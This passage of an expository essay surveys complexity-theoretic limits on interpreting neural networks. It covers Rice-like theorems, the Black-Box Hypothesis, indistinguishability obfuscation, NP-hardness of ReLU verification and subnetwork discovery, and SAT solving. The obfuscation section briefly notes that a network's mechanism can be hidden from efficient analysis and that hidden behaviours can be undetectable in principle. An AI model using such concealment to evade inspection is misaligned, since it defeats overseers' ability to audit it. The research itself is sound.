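The odd numbers satisfy this condition, since it is easy to write down an odd or even number of any length, but a set with enormous gaps does not. The primes satisfy it only if there is a fast method of finding long primes without random choices. Some condition like this seems necessary, because Hemaspaandra and Rothe also showed that if A or its complement is finite, the property can't be SPP-hard unless SPP lies within P^NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time when any NP question can be answered in a single step. They consider that containment unlikely.

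The conclusion is simpler if the reduction can make random choices. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed how to add random conditions to a circuit so that, if the circuit accepts any input, there is a reasonable chance that exactly one accepted input remains. Borchert and Stephan used this to show that every nontrivial counting property is hard for NP or coNP under randomised reductions.

The difficulty also depends on the types of gate. To find out whether a circuit made only of AND and OR gates accepts any input, it is enough to test the input of all ones. *Complexity Classifications for Different Equivalence and Audit Problems for Boolean Circuits* (Böhler, Creignou and colleagues, 2012) cites H. R. Lewis's 1979 theorem that finding out whether a circuit accepts any input is NP-complete if its gates can together compute x AND (NOT y), and takes polynomial time otherwise. The paper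 proves a similar division for the problem of whether two circuits compute the same function. Neural networks fall in the hard case of Lewis's theorem because a single unit can compute max(0, x − y), which equals x AND (NOT y) when x and y are bits.

However, few questions about a network are about counting properties. "Rejects no message" is a counting property, but "rejects every message that contains this word" is not, because it depends on which messages the network rejects.

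### Networks that change over time

More recent work proves Rice-like theorems for *automata networks*, which biologists use to model interacting genes and cells. An automata network has n units, each in one of q states. At every time step, a Boolean circuit computes each unit's next state from the current states of all the units. The network's dynamics form a graph with a point for each of the qⁿ configurations and an arrow from each configuration to the next. This graph can be exponentially larger than the circuit.

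*Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds* (Goubault–Larrecq and Perrot, 2025) considers every property of this graph expressible in monadic second-order logic. Formulas in this logic can refer to all or some configurations, to sets of configurations, and to whether one configuration leads to another. A formula is nontrivial if it is true of infinitely many possible graphs and false of infinitely many others. For every nontrivial formula, deciding whether it is true of a given network is NP-hard or coNP-hard. For instance, deciding whether some configuration leads to itself is NP-complete, and deciding whether every configuration does is coNP-complete. Earlier papers had proved this hardness, and Goubault–Larrecq and Perrot showed that the reduction needs only logarithmic memory.

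The reduction starts from a logical formula S with s variables and constructs a network whose graph is a long chain of small pieces, including one for each of the 2ˢ assignments of truth values. Each of these pieces has one shape if its assignment makes S true and another if it makes S false. The shapes are chosen so that a single piece of the first shape determines whether the whole graph has the property. The circuit remains small because it only has to compute which piece a configuration belongs to.

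A recurrent network with fixed precision and no further input is an automata network whose units are the bits of its state. The theorem therefore applies to questions such as whether the network has a state it never leaves. But it doesn't apply to questions about a particular state, since the theorem's formulas can't be used to specify one.

### The scaled-down conjecture

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, took a different approach. They observed that Rice's theorem and the hardness of satisfiability both seem to suggest that the only useful thing to do with a program is run it. "Outputs 0 when every input bit is 0" is easy to decide, but one run is enough, so it isn't a counterexample to this idea. Their "scaled-down Rice's theorem" is a conjecture:

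> If a polynomial-time algorithm can decide a semantic property of circuits from their descriptions, then a polynomial-time algorithm can also decide it by running the circuit on inputs of its choice, knowing only the circuit's size.

Both algorithms may make random choices, as long as they are right with probability greater than 2/3 on every circuit. The property "gives the same output on all zeros as on all ones" fits the conjecture, since two runs decide it. But an algorithm that can only run the circuit may need about 2ⁿ runs to decide whether it "accepts some input", because the circuit may accept only one of its 2ⁿ inputs. According to the conjecture, no fast algorithm can decide this property from the circuit's description either. Proving the conjecture would therefore also prove that P and NP differ.

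Interpretability researchers hope to learn things from a network's weights that testing would not reveal. If the conjecture is true, any semantic property that an efficient algorithm could reliably determine from the description of every circuit could also be determined efficiently by testing. The conjecture doesn't rule out learning more by reading a particular circuit, or circuits from some restricted class. It also doesn't apply to mechanistic claims, which aren't semantic.

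### The version that fails

Barak and colleagues could not settle the conjecture, but they refuted a stronger version that extends it to *promise problems*. In a promise problem, the algorithm has to be right only about circuits in two specified sets, one for "yes" and one for "no", and may answer anything for other circuits. The refutation assumes, as much of cryptography does, that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

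Two programs illustrate the idea. Program C contains two long random strings, α and β. It outputs β when its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes the text of another program, runs it on α for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has the text of C can give it to D, which will output 1. If we replace C with a program that always outputs 0, D will output 0. But someone who can only run the two programs would have to guess α or β to notice the difference. Rewriting C doesn't hide the difference, because D can also run the rewritten text.

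Circuits need a more elaborate construction because their inputs have a fixed length, so a circuit can't simply take its own description as input. Barak and colleagues constructed a family of circuits whose original descriptions can be efficiently recovered from any circuit that computes the same function. But if an efficient algorithm can only run a randomly chosen member of the family, it can't predict a certain secret bit noticeably better than by guessing. For circuits that compute a function from this family, it is therefore easy to decide whether the secret bit is 1 from the circuit's description, but infeasible to decide by testing.

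Without that promise, the algorithm would also have to recognise circuits outside the family. Some of these might differ from a member on only one input, and finding such a difference may require comparing two circuits on every input. The refutation therefore doesn't apply to the original conjecture.

Barak and colleagues showed that the result extends to shallow circuits. If a certain kind of product of two primes is hard to factor, some families of constant-depth threshold circuits (TC⁰) reveal much more to someone who reads the circuits than to someone who only tests them on inputs.

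### What remains open

*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) calls the original conjecture the *Black-Box Hypothesis* and gives evidence that it would be hard to refute. A property is *sensitive* at a function if changing the function's output on a single input can change whether the function has the property. Suppose a property is easy to decide from descriptions, but is sensitive to exponentially many such changes at some function with a fairly small circuit. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that circuits of subexponential size, 2^(o(n)), could then determine whether a given n-input circuit of subexponential size accepts at least one input.

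When they wrote, such a result would have contradicted a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it seemed unlikely. The refutation of that hypothesis in 2026 weakens this reason for doubt but doesn't provide the circuits. The refutation concerns 3-SAT, and the usual translation of a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for every gate, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of variables may not be fast relative to the number of inputs.

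The hypothesis was "still a major open problem" when Chapman and Williams studied it in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (2021), and *Fine-Grained Complexity via Quantum Natural Proofs* (2025) still calls it a hypothesis. Chapman and Williams proved it for some very weak analyzers. For example, constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates can't decide any nontrivial semantic property of arbitrary circuits from their descriptions.

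Their proof resembles the proof of Rice's theorem. Let f be a function that has small circuits but that the analyst can't compute, and let C₁ and C₂ be circuits, only one of which has the property. For any string y, one can write a circuit that computes f(y) and then behaves like C₁ or C₂, depending on the result. If the analyst could decide whether this circuit has the property, it could compute f(y), which contradicts the choice of f. The proof works because the analyst is weaker than the circuits it examines. It can't even evaluate every circuit on one input, so the result doesn't show that a more powerful analyst would fail.

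The argument may still matter for automated interpretability if a transformer has to answer in a single forward pass. In one pass, a log-precision transformer can compute only functions in TC⁰. Most theorists believe that some function with polynomial-size circuits lies outside TC⁰. If so, the theorem of Chapman and Williams implies that no such transformer can decide a nontrivial semantic property of every circuit it is given. Letting the transformer write out intermediate steps or use tools would avoid this limit.

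### Obfuscation

An *obfuscator* rewrites a circuit so that it still computes the same function but is harder to understand. Ideally, reading the new circuit would reveal only what one could learn by running it. Impagliazzo and colleagues note that the Black-Box Hypothesis would follow if such an obfuscator existed, because reading an obfuscated circuit would be no better than running it. But Barak and colleagues used the circuits they constructed to prove that no obfuscator can achieve this for every circuit, if one-way functions exist.

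Cryptographers therefore turned to a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO. Barak and colleagues define it for any two circuits of the same size that compute the same function. After one of them is obfuscated, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell which one it was with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. This is difficult to achieve quickly, but easy if running time doesn't matter. The obfuscator can search through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the same function. Both circuits lead to the same output, so it contains no trace of which one the obfuscator started from.

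Suppose one network has an internal value that indicates whether a text is in French, and another computes the same function without such a value. If someone converted both to circuits of equal size and obfuscated them with iO, no efficient algorithm could tell which one came from the network with that value. One could still describe the obfuscated circuit's mechanism correctly, gate by gate, but this description would not reveal how the original worked. Barak and colleagues point out that the definition of iO gives no direct guarantee about circuits that compute different functions, so iO doesn't necessarily hide what the circuit does.

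*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) constructs an efficient obfuscator on the assumption that four problems are hard:

- **SXDH**: given gᵃ and gᵇ in certain algebraic groups, tell gᵃᵇ from a random element.
- **Learning with errors (LWE)**: recover secret numbers from many linear equations, each with a small error.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN)**: recover them when most equations are exact but some are completely wrong.
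- **Pseudorandom generators in NC⁰**: tell a generator's output from random bits, when each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

All four assumptions remain unproved in late 2026, and proving any of them would prove that P and NP differ. They require the problems to be hard even for attackers with subexponential time. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't contradict this by itself, because an attack may take far fewer than 2ᵏ steps on a problem of size k and still take 2^(k^ε) steps for some small ε > 0.

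The assumptions may not hold. In September 2026, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argued that AI might break the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption. In November, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of AI discoveries too dangerous to publish. The rumours are a reason not to treat iO as established, though they don't refute the assumptions. If one of the four assumptions proved false, this construction would lose its security proof, but another construction might still work.

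Nobody could apply the construction to a large network today. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik, 2026) describes iO as a way to hide a program's code rather than its data. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik, 2026) estimates that the most conservative constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer design called diamond iO is much faster, but it is still impractical and relies on less tested assumptions.

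Ilango and Lombardi (2025) show that iO could in theory turn worst-case hardness of circuit satisfiability into average-case hardness, if it is secure against subexponential attacks. Circuits drawn at random from a suitable distribution would then probably be hard to analyse, whereas worst-case hardness only implies that some hard circuits exist. Cryptographic work has also shown that hidden behaviours in a network can be undetectable in principle.

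If the assumptions hold, an obfuscator can produce circuits from which no efficient algorithm can find out how the originals worked. Training aims to reduce a network's errors, and the theorems about obfuscation don't show that training produces such circuits.

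## How hard the decidable questions are

People may never be able to answer many ordinary questions about a forward pass, even if all of them are decidable. For many natural questions about neural networks, no algorithm can be both fast and correct on every network unless P equals NP, which few theorists expect. This argument for pessimism claims less than the one from Rice's theorem, but it applies to finite networks with fixed precision.

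### A logic puzzle written as a network

The basic argument turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. Each *clause* of such a formula joins three variables or negated variables with OR, and a solution must satisfy every clause. The network's units are of the kind that replaces a negative result with zero, called *ReLU* units (short for "rectified linear unit"). Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show how to build logic gates from these units. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then:

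- NOT x = max(0, 1 − x)
- x AND y AND z = max(0, x + y + z − 2)
- x OR y OR z = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z)

The formula for OR follows from the formulas for NOT and AND, because "x OR y OR z" is false only when NOT x, NOT y and NOT z are all true.

Take the formula

> (a OR b OR c) AND (NOT a OR NOT b OR c) AND (NOT a OR b OR NOT c) AND (a OR NOT b OR NOT c)

We give each clause one unit, which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds:

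> v₁ = max(0, 1 − a − b − c)
> v₂ = max(0, a + b − c − 1)
> v₃ = max(0, a − b + c − 1)
> v₄ = max(0, b + c − a − 1)

For instance, v₂ is the inner part of the OR gate with 1 − a, 1 − b and c in place of x, y and z. A final unit applies AND to the four clauses, which simplifies to

> y = max(0, 1 − v₁ − v₂ − v₃ − v₄)

If a and b are 1 and c is 0, the second clause fails, so v₂ = 1 and y = 0. If only a is 1, every clause holds, so y = 1. The network outputs 1 on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula.

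The same recipe turns a formula with m clauses into a network with m + 1 units, and a computer can write out the network almost as quickly as it reads the formula. An algorithm that quickly decided whether such a network ever outputs 1 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, so the question is NP-hard. Like the same question about Boolean circuits, it is also in NP, so it is NP-complete. Safety claims are usually the opposite, that a network *never* gives a certain output, and checking them is coNP-complete.

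If the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, like the brightness of a pixel, the construction fails. When every variable is ½, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause unit stays at zero and the network outputs 1 whatever the formula is. To fix this, we compute d(x) = x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is the distance from x to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If the final unit subtracts these distances along with the clause units, y reaches 1 only when every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The problem also stays in NP. A list of the units that are at zero for a suitable input serves as a proof. The network is linear wherever exactly those units are at zero, so linear programming can check in polynomial time that such an input exists.

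Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, also by a reduction from 3-SAT. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between the inputs and the output.

Each hidden unit in such a network has a one-sentence explanation, such as "outputs 1 if the second clause fails". If there are thousands of variables and clauses, someone could know all these explanations and still be unable to find out whether the network ever outputs 1.

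### Explaining a single decision

Barceló and colleagues used complexity theory to test the common belief that some kinds of model are easier to interpret than others. They call one class of models more interpretable than another, with respect to some question, if the question falls into a lower complexity class for it. Their models take a list of bits and output a single bit:

- A *perceptron* outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant is at least zero.
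- A *free binary decision diagram* is a flow chart that asks for one input bit at a time and never asks for the same bit twice on the way to an answer. Decision trees are a special case.
- A *multilayer perceptron* is an ordinary feedforward network of ReLU units.

They illustrate their questions with a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. An author whose paper it rejects might want to know the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, such as adding a better motivation and deleting two formulas. The author might also ask for a *sufficient reason*, a set of features that guarantees rejection whatever the rest of the paper is like. Having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points could be one. The author might also ask how many of the possible papers with certain features the model would accept.

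| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k input bits flip the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
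| How many inputs with these features does the model accept? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

*Σ₂ᵖ* is the class of problems of the form "is there an x such that every y passes a certain quick test?" Finding a small sufficient reason has this form because it means choosing a small set of features and showing that no setting of the others changes the answer. *#P* is the class of problems that involve counting solutions that are each quick to check, such as the assignments that satisfy a formula. Most theorists think #P-complete problems are harder than anything in Σ₂ᵖ.

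Perceptrons are easy to analyse because their inputs don't interact. Suppose a perceptron has weights 3, −5 and −2 and the constant 5, and the input is (1, 0, 1). The total is 3 − 2 + 5 = 6, which is positive, so the output is 1. Flipping the second bit lowers the total more than any other single flip, but only to 1, so the output stays the same. Flipping the first bit as well lowers the total to −2, so the smallest change that flips the output has two bits. In general, one ranks the bits by how much flipping them lowers the total, then flips them in that order until the output changes. For a decision diagram, one works backwards from the final answers and calculates the fewest bits that would have to change to reach the opposite answer from each point.

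Neither shortcut works for a multilayer perceptron, whose units can combine inputs in any way a logic formula can. Barceló and colleagues prove this question NP-hard using the *vertex cover* problem, which asks whether a graph has a set of at most k vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. They give each vertex a variable and each edge the clause "this end OR that end", then turn the formula into a network using the gates above. The network outputs 0 on the all-zeros input. Changing at most k bits can make it output 1 exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of size at most k.

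The results support the common view that neural networks are harder to interpret than decision trees, but they also show the limits of measuring interpretability this way. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually regard as transparent. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as trees get larger, so a person can still easily follow a tree with a dozen branches. The results also don't give an overall ranking of perceptrons and decision diagrams, since each is easier for some questions. For perceptrons, the counting question is #P-complete to answer exactly but quick to answer approximately. Multilayer perceptrons have no such fast approximation under standard assumptions. Barceló and colleagues accept that most definitions of interpretability depend on people, and they don't present theirs as definitive.

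### Small parameters and the role of depth

All the hardness results for multilayer perceptrons in the table hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so we can't use classes such as NP to tell whether deeper networks are harder to interpret. Barceló and colleagues instead used *parameterized complexity*, the study of whether a hard problem becomes easy when some number that describes it is small.

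Vertex cover becomes easy when k is small. An algorithm can pick any edge that the set doesn't yet cover. One of the edge's two ends must be in the set, so the algorithm tries both, and continues in the same way until the set has k vertices. This gives at most 2ᵏ cases, each taking one pass through the graph. If k is 10, that means at most 1,024 passes, even for a graph with a million vertices. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and f depends only on k but can grow arbitrarily fast.

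The *clique* problem asks whether a graph has k vertices that are all neighbours of each other. Like vertex cover, it is NP-complete, but nobody knows a comparable algorithm for it. Trying every set of ten vertices in a graph with a million would take about 10⁵³ checks. Cleverer methods exist, but in all of them the exponent of n grows with k. A problem is *W[1]-hard* if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for clique. The standard conjecture is that clique has no such algorithm.

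Barceló and colleagues found a difference between shallow and deep networks when the parameter is the number of changed bits. Their result covers networks whose weights have few digits relative to the number of units, and it uses a hierarchy of complexity classes that they define with circuits of majority gates. If each class in the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one before, then for every t ≥ 1, finding the smallest change that flips an answer is strictly harder for networks with 9t + 27 layers than for networks with 3t + 3 layers (36 layers versus 6 when t = 1). The problem is still hard for shallow networks, since even with 6 layers it is hard for the lowest class in the hierarchy.

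### Searching for subnetworks

Sufficient reasons concern a network's inputs, whereas interpretability researchers often look for the part of the network that carries out a behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard such subnetworks are to find in multilayer perceptrons. In their definitions, a subnetwork is a set of units together with all the connections between them:

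- A subnetwork is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the whole network after someone deletes all the other units.
- It is *minimal* if no smaller selection of its units is also sufficient. A network can have many minimal subnetworks of different sizes, and a *minimum* one has the fewest units of all.
- It is *quasi-minimal* if it is sufficient and one knows at least one unit whose removal would change its output. Any number of its other units may be superfluous.
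- A set of units is *necessary* if every sufficient subnetwork contains at least one of them. Input and output units can't count here, because every sufficient subnetwork contains them anyway.

Each definition has a *local* version, which concerns one or more given inputs, and a *global* version, which concerns all possible inputs.

Finding a small sufficient subnetwork is NP-complete even for one given input. To prove this, Adolfi and colleagues take a graph and a number k and build a network with four layers:

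1. A single input unit receives the value 1.
2. Each vertex of the graph has a unit that copies the input.
3. Each edge has a unit that outputs 1 if the units for both of its ends output 1.
4. The output unit outputs 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge units output 1.

They then ask for a sufficient subnetwork with at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units. Suppose the graph is a square and k is 3, so the limit is 8 units. The whole network has ten units and outputs 1, since all four edge units are active. A sufficient subnetwork needs three edge units, the units for the corners those edges touch, and the input and output units. Any three sides of a square touch all four corners, so this takes 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 units, one too many. If we add a diagonal to the square, three of the edges form a triangle with only three corners, and 8 units are enough. In general, a subnetwork within the limit exists exactly when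 the graph has a clique of size k.

The number of possible inputs doesn't matter in this problem, because it concerns a single input and anyone can run the network on it. The difficulty comes entirely from choosing among exponentially many subnetworks. No known method makes this search easy in general, although some searches over exponentially many candidates are easy.

The network in this construction has four layers, one input, one output and no weight larger than 1, and the subnetwork's size and the constants depend only on k. The search is therefore W[1]-hard even when the parameter combines the depth, the number of inputs and outputs, the size of the weights and constants, and the size of the subnetwork. The search stays hard because the layers can still be wide. Adding the width to the parameter makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but only because the whole network is then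 small enough to try every subnetwork.

Here are the main results for other searches:

| What to find or decide | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient subnetwork with at most k units | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A minimal sufficient subnetwork with at most k units | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A minimal sufficient subnetwork of any size | Open | Open |
| A quasi-minimal sufficient subnetwork | Polynomial time | Open |
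| The number of sufficient subnetworks with at most k units | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| A necessary set of at most k units | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| At most k units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k units that carry one input's output over to others | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any k units from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
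| Units active on one list of inputs and inactive on another | Polynomial time | Open |

In *activation patching*, a common experimental technique, a researcher runs the network on one input but overwrites some units with the values they had on a different input, to see whether the output changes to match. Removing units, called *ablation*, is also common. Either experiment takes a few forward passes for a chosen set of units, but finding a small set that has the desired effect is hard.

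Requiring a subnetwork to work on all inputs makes the search harder still. The local problem is in NP, so one can efficiently translate it into a satisfiability problem and give it to a SAT solver, a program that can often find satisfying assignments even for large formulas. The global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and most theorists think it has no such translation. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a subnetwork matches the network on test data but not elsewhere. A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on complexity theory, is that a search that compares outputs only on test data doesn't favor subnetworks that also match on other inputs.

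#### Approximate answers

A researcher might settle for a subnetwork that is nearly as small as possible. Adolfi and colleagues show that if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee sufficient subnetworks arbitrarily close, in percentage terms, to the minimum size. This result does not rule out an algorithm that guarantees at most twice the minimum, for example. For necessary sets, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a size within a fixed multiple of the minimum, however large the multiple. For sufficient subnetworks, they also rule out guarantees of coming within a fixed number of units of the minimum. Under further standard conjectures, they rule out several kinds of algorithm that use random choices or make occasional mistakes.

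The most helpful parameter is the number of units under examination. Suppose someone wants to know whether a set of 20 units is redundant, meaning that removing any of them, alone or together, leaves the output on a particular input unchanged. There are about a million subsets to try, and each takes one forward pass, however large the rest of the network is. Adolfi and colleagues prove that checking redundancy for all inputs at once is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter also includes the number of input units.

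#### What one can find quickly

A quasi-minimal subnetwork for a given input is easy to find by binary search. The units are put in any order, to be deleted one by one. The full network gives the right output, and the network with every unit deleted doesn't, so the output must go wrong at some point along the list. The search first tests the network with the first half of the list deleted. If the output is still right, it must go wrong somewhere in the second half, and otherwise somewhere in the first. The search keeps halving the stretch until it finds a subnetwork that gives the right output but fails when the next unit on the list is deleted. That subnetwork is quasi-minimal. For a million units, this takes about 20 tests.

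The output may go wrong and recover several times along the list, but the method still finds one point where the output goes wrong. The subnetwork it finds isn't necessarily small. A researcher can make a small one more likely by putting the units that seem least important first, for instance by using the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each unit.

A search that deletes one unit at a time for as long as the output stays the same can stop before it reaches a minimal subnetwork. Suppose the output depends on whether two units have equal values. Deleting either unit alone changes the output, but deleting both does not. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a minimal subnetwork when there is no limit on its size.

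Adolfi and colleagues use these results to interpret a method for automated subnetwork discovery that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. The method goes through a network's components and removes each one that has little effect on the output. Because it runs in polynomial time, it probably can't find minimal sufficient subnetworks in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this is why it sometimes produces interesting results and why its subnetworks can contain superfluous parts or fail on new inputs.

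Finding units that respond to a concept is also easy in this framework. Given a list of French texts and a list of English texts, we can run the network on all of them and select the units that are active on every French text and no English text. This takes polynomial time because the units only have to meet this condition on the listed texts.

The theorems concern multilayer perceptrons, not transformers. But each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron, so Adolfi and colleagues expect the results to matter for any attempt to find subnetworks of individual units in language models.

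### When covering all inputs is easier

In 2024, Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz extended the framework of Barceló and colleagues to compare the difficulty of explaining a single decision with that of explaining a network on all inputs. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows how the second can be easier. Simas asks which inputs one can remove from a system without ever changing its decisions.

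An input is *relevant* if, for some setting of the other inputs, changing it alone changes the decision. When every combination of input values can occur, the relevant inputs together always determine the decision, and any other set that does so must include all of them, so they form the one smallest set. To prove that this set has more than k members, one can name k + 1 relevant inputs and give, for each, two cases that differ only in that input and lead to different decisions. The question of whether k inputs are enough for all cases is therefore in coNP. For a single decision, the same question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because many sets of inputs may each be enough to determine the decision, and one has to search among them.

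Even so, Simas proves that checking whether a single input is irrelevant is coNP-complete for systems described by Boolean circuits. The same holds for ReLU networks, because ReLU units can implement the circuits' gates. The problem also becomes harder if some combinations of inputs can't occur. Suppose two input bits are always equal, and the decision depends on their common value. Either bit is then enough on its own, so there is no longer a unique smallest set. Simas shows that choosing a small enough set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for circuits with input restrictions of this kind. Explaining a network exhaustively may involve this harder problem, because the explanation has to cover exactly the permitted inputs.

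Simas also gives a practical example, a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits by reading each image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven of the blocks are enough to reproduce every decision on 510 test images, but 15 are needed for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. Each of the tree's final branches covers a simple range of block values, so Simas could determine this by comparing branches instead of trying every image. An ordinary neural network doesn't come with such a list of branches.

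### Combining simple models

Some researchers hope to make models interpretable by building them from simple parts. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies *ensembles*, which combine the votes of several models. It takes polynomial time to check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for the decision of a single decision tree or linear model. Checking this for an ensemble of either kind is coNP-complete, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. These problems remain hard even if every model in the ensemble has a small, fixed size.

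Two linear models are enough to make an ensemble hard to explain. For example, each input bit might determine whether a certain number is included in a sum. One model can check that the sum is at least T, and the other that it is at most T. Each check is trivial, but finding an input that passes both means finding a subset of the numbers that adds up to exactly T, which is NP-complete. By contrast, an ensemble of only a few decision trees allows polynomial-time algorithms for several kinds of explanation. Explaining an ensemble of neural networks is in the same complexity classes as explaining a single network, which is already hard.

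This matters for attempts to explain a large network unit by unit. Each unit in the 3-SAT network is a linear model followed by a cutoff at zero, and is easy to understand on its own. The difficulty is in finding inputs that meet many simple conditions at once.

A design that prevents inputs from interacting can avoid some of the difficulty. In an *additive* model, a separate component processes each input, and the model adds up the results:

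> f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + βₙfₙ(xₙ)

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyses additive models, including ones whose components are neural networks. If each input can take only a few values, one can run every component on every value and write the results in a short table. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, or the smallest change that flips a decision, then takes polynomial time. But finding out whether an input ever matters is still coNP-complete, because it depends on which totals the other inputs can produce. If the inputs can take a very large range of values, the tables become too long, and the first two problems are hard again. An additive model also can't represent a function as simple as "exactly one of these two inputs is 1", which limits its use as a replacement for an ordinary network.

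### Which algorithms the theorems limit

Like Rice's theorem, these results are about algorithms that must succeed on every network of a certain kind. If P and NP differ, any polynomial-time algorithm for one of the NP-hard problems gives a wrong answer, or none, for infinitely many networks. The theorems don't identify those networks or show that training produces them. They also don't set a minimum time for answering one question about one network, because a program can have that answer built in, which is also why a single question is always decidable.

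Adolfi and colleagues go slightly further by ruling out fast algorithms that make only a few mistakes. But the number of mistakes has to be small relative to the number of possible networks of a given size, which grows exponentially with size. An algorithm could make far more mistakes than the theorem covers and still be right about almost all networks.

The limits apply to an AI system doing the research as much as to a human researcher. An AI system running on a computer is an algorithm, so if P and NP differ, it can't solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, however intelligent it is. The same is true of a person using any method that a computer could imitate efficiently. But the limits don't prevent either of them from explaining the networks they encounter, using a method that sometimes answers "don't know", or designing networks that are easier to analyse.

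However, we can ask a very large number of questions about a single network, as with the transformer that evaluates threshold circuits. For any maximum formula size, we can use the gates above to build a network that takes a 3-SAT formula and an assignment of truth values, and outputs 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula. This network is not much larger than its input. If we fix the formula, asking whether any assignment makes the network output 1 is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

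Suppose these networks, at every size, had exhaustive explanations that were reasonably short and let readers answer every question of this kind quickly. One could then build those explanations into circuits that solve 3-SAT with only polynomially many gates, but most theorists doubt that such circuits exist. This limit would apply even if someone had unlimited time to write the explanations, because it concerns how quickly readers can use them.

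The example has some relevance to practice. For short formulas, a language model that can reliably check whether an assignment satisfies a formula in its prompt is a network of this kind. A method that could always tell whether some continuation of a prompt leads the model to answer "yes" would also determine whether those formulas are satisfiable. SAT solvers easily handle formulas with a few dozen variables, so this is no obstacle to such a method at that size. A model that often makes mistakes on longer formulas would not give a reliable way to solve them.

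## Whether worst-case hardness applies to trained networks

The NP-hardness results establish that some networks are hard to analyse, if P and NP differ. They do not establish the stronger claim that most networks are hard to analyse, or the separate claim that the networks people train are. Someone who says that neural networks are intractable to explain could mean any of the three.

Whether most networks are hard to analyse depends on how they are sampled, and choosing weights at random doesn't produce anything like a trained network. Training may start from random weights, but it then adjusts them over many steps to fit structured data. The hardness proofs use a third kind of network, whose weights are calculated from a logical formula or a graph. So whether trained networks are hard to analyse is largely an empirical question.

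### SAT solvers as a precedent

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solvable in practice. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with more than a million variables, which engineers generate when they check chip designs or look for bugs in software.

Most of these solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. The solver guesses the value of one variable and works out which other values this forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Suppose the formula contains the clauses (NOT a OR NOT b OR c) and (NOT a OR NOT b OR NOT c), and the solver has guessed that a and b are true. One clause then forces c to be true and the other forces it to be false. The solver adds the clause (NOT a OR NOT b), which rules out every assignment in which a and b are both true,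 a quarter of the total. On many practical formulas, a manageable number of such clauses is enough to find a solution or prove that none exists.

Most randomly generated formulas with about 4.3 clauses per variable are hard in practice. One with well under a thousand variables can be too hard for the best solvers, even though engineers' formulas a thousand times as long are often easy. Formulas that encode the search for a cipher's secret key are also hard, because cryptographers design ciphers to resist such searches. Even a formula with an obvious answer can be hard. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the style of reasoning behind CDCL needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole.

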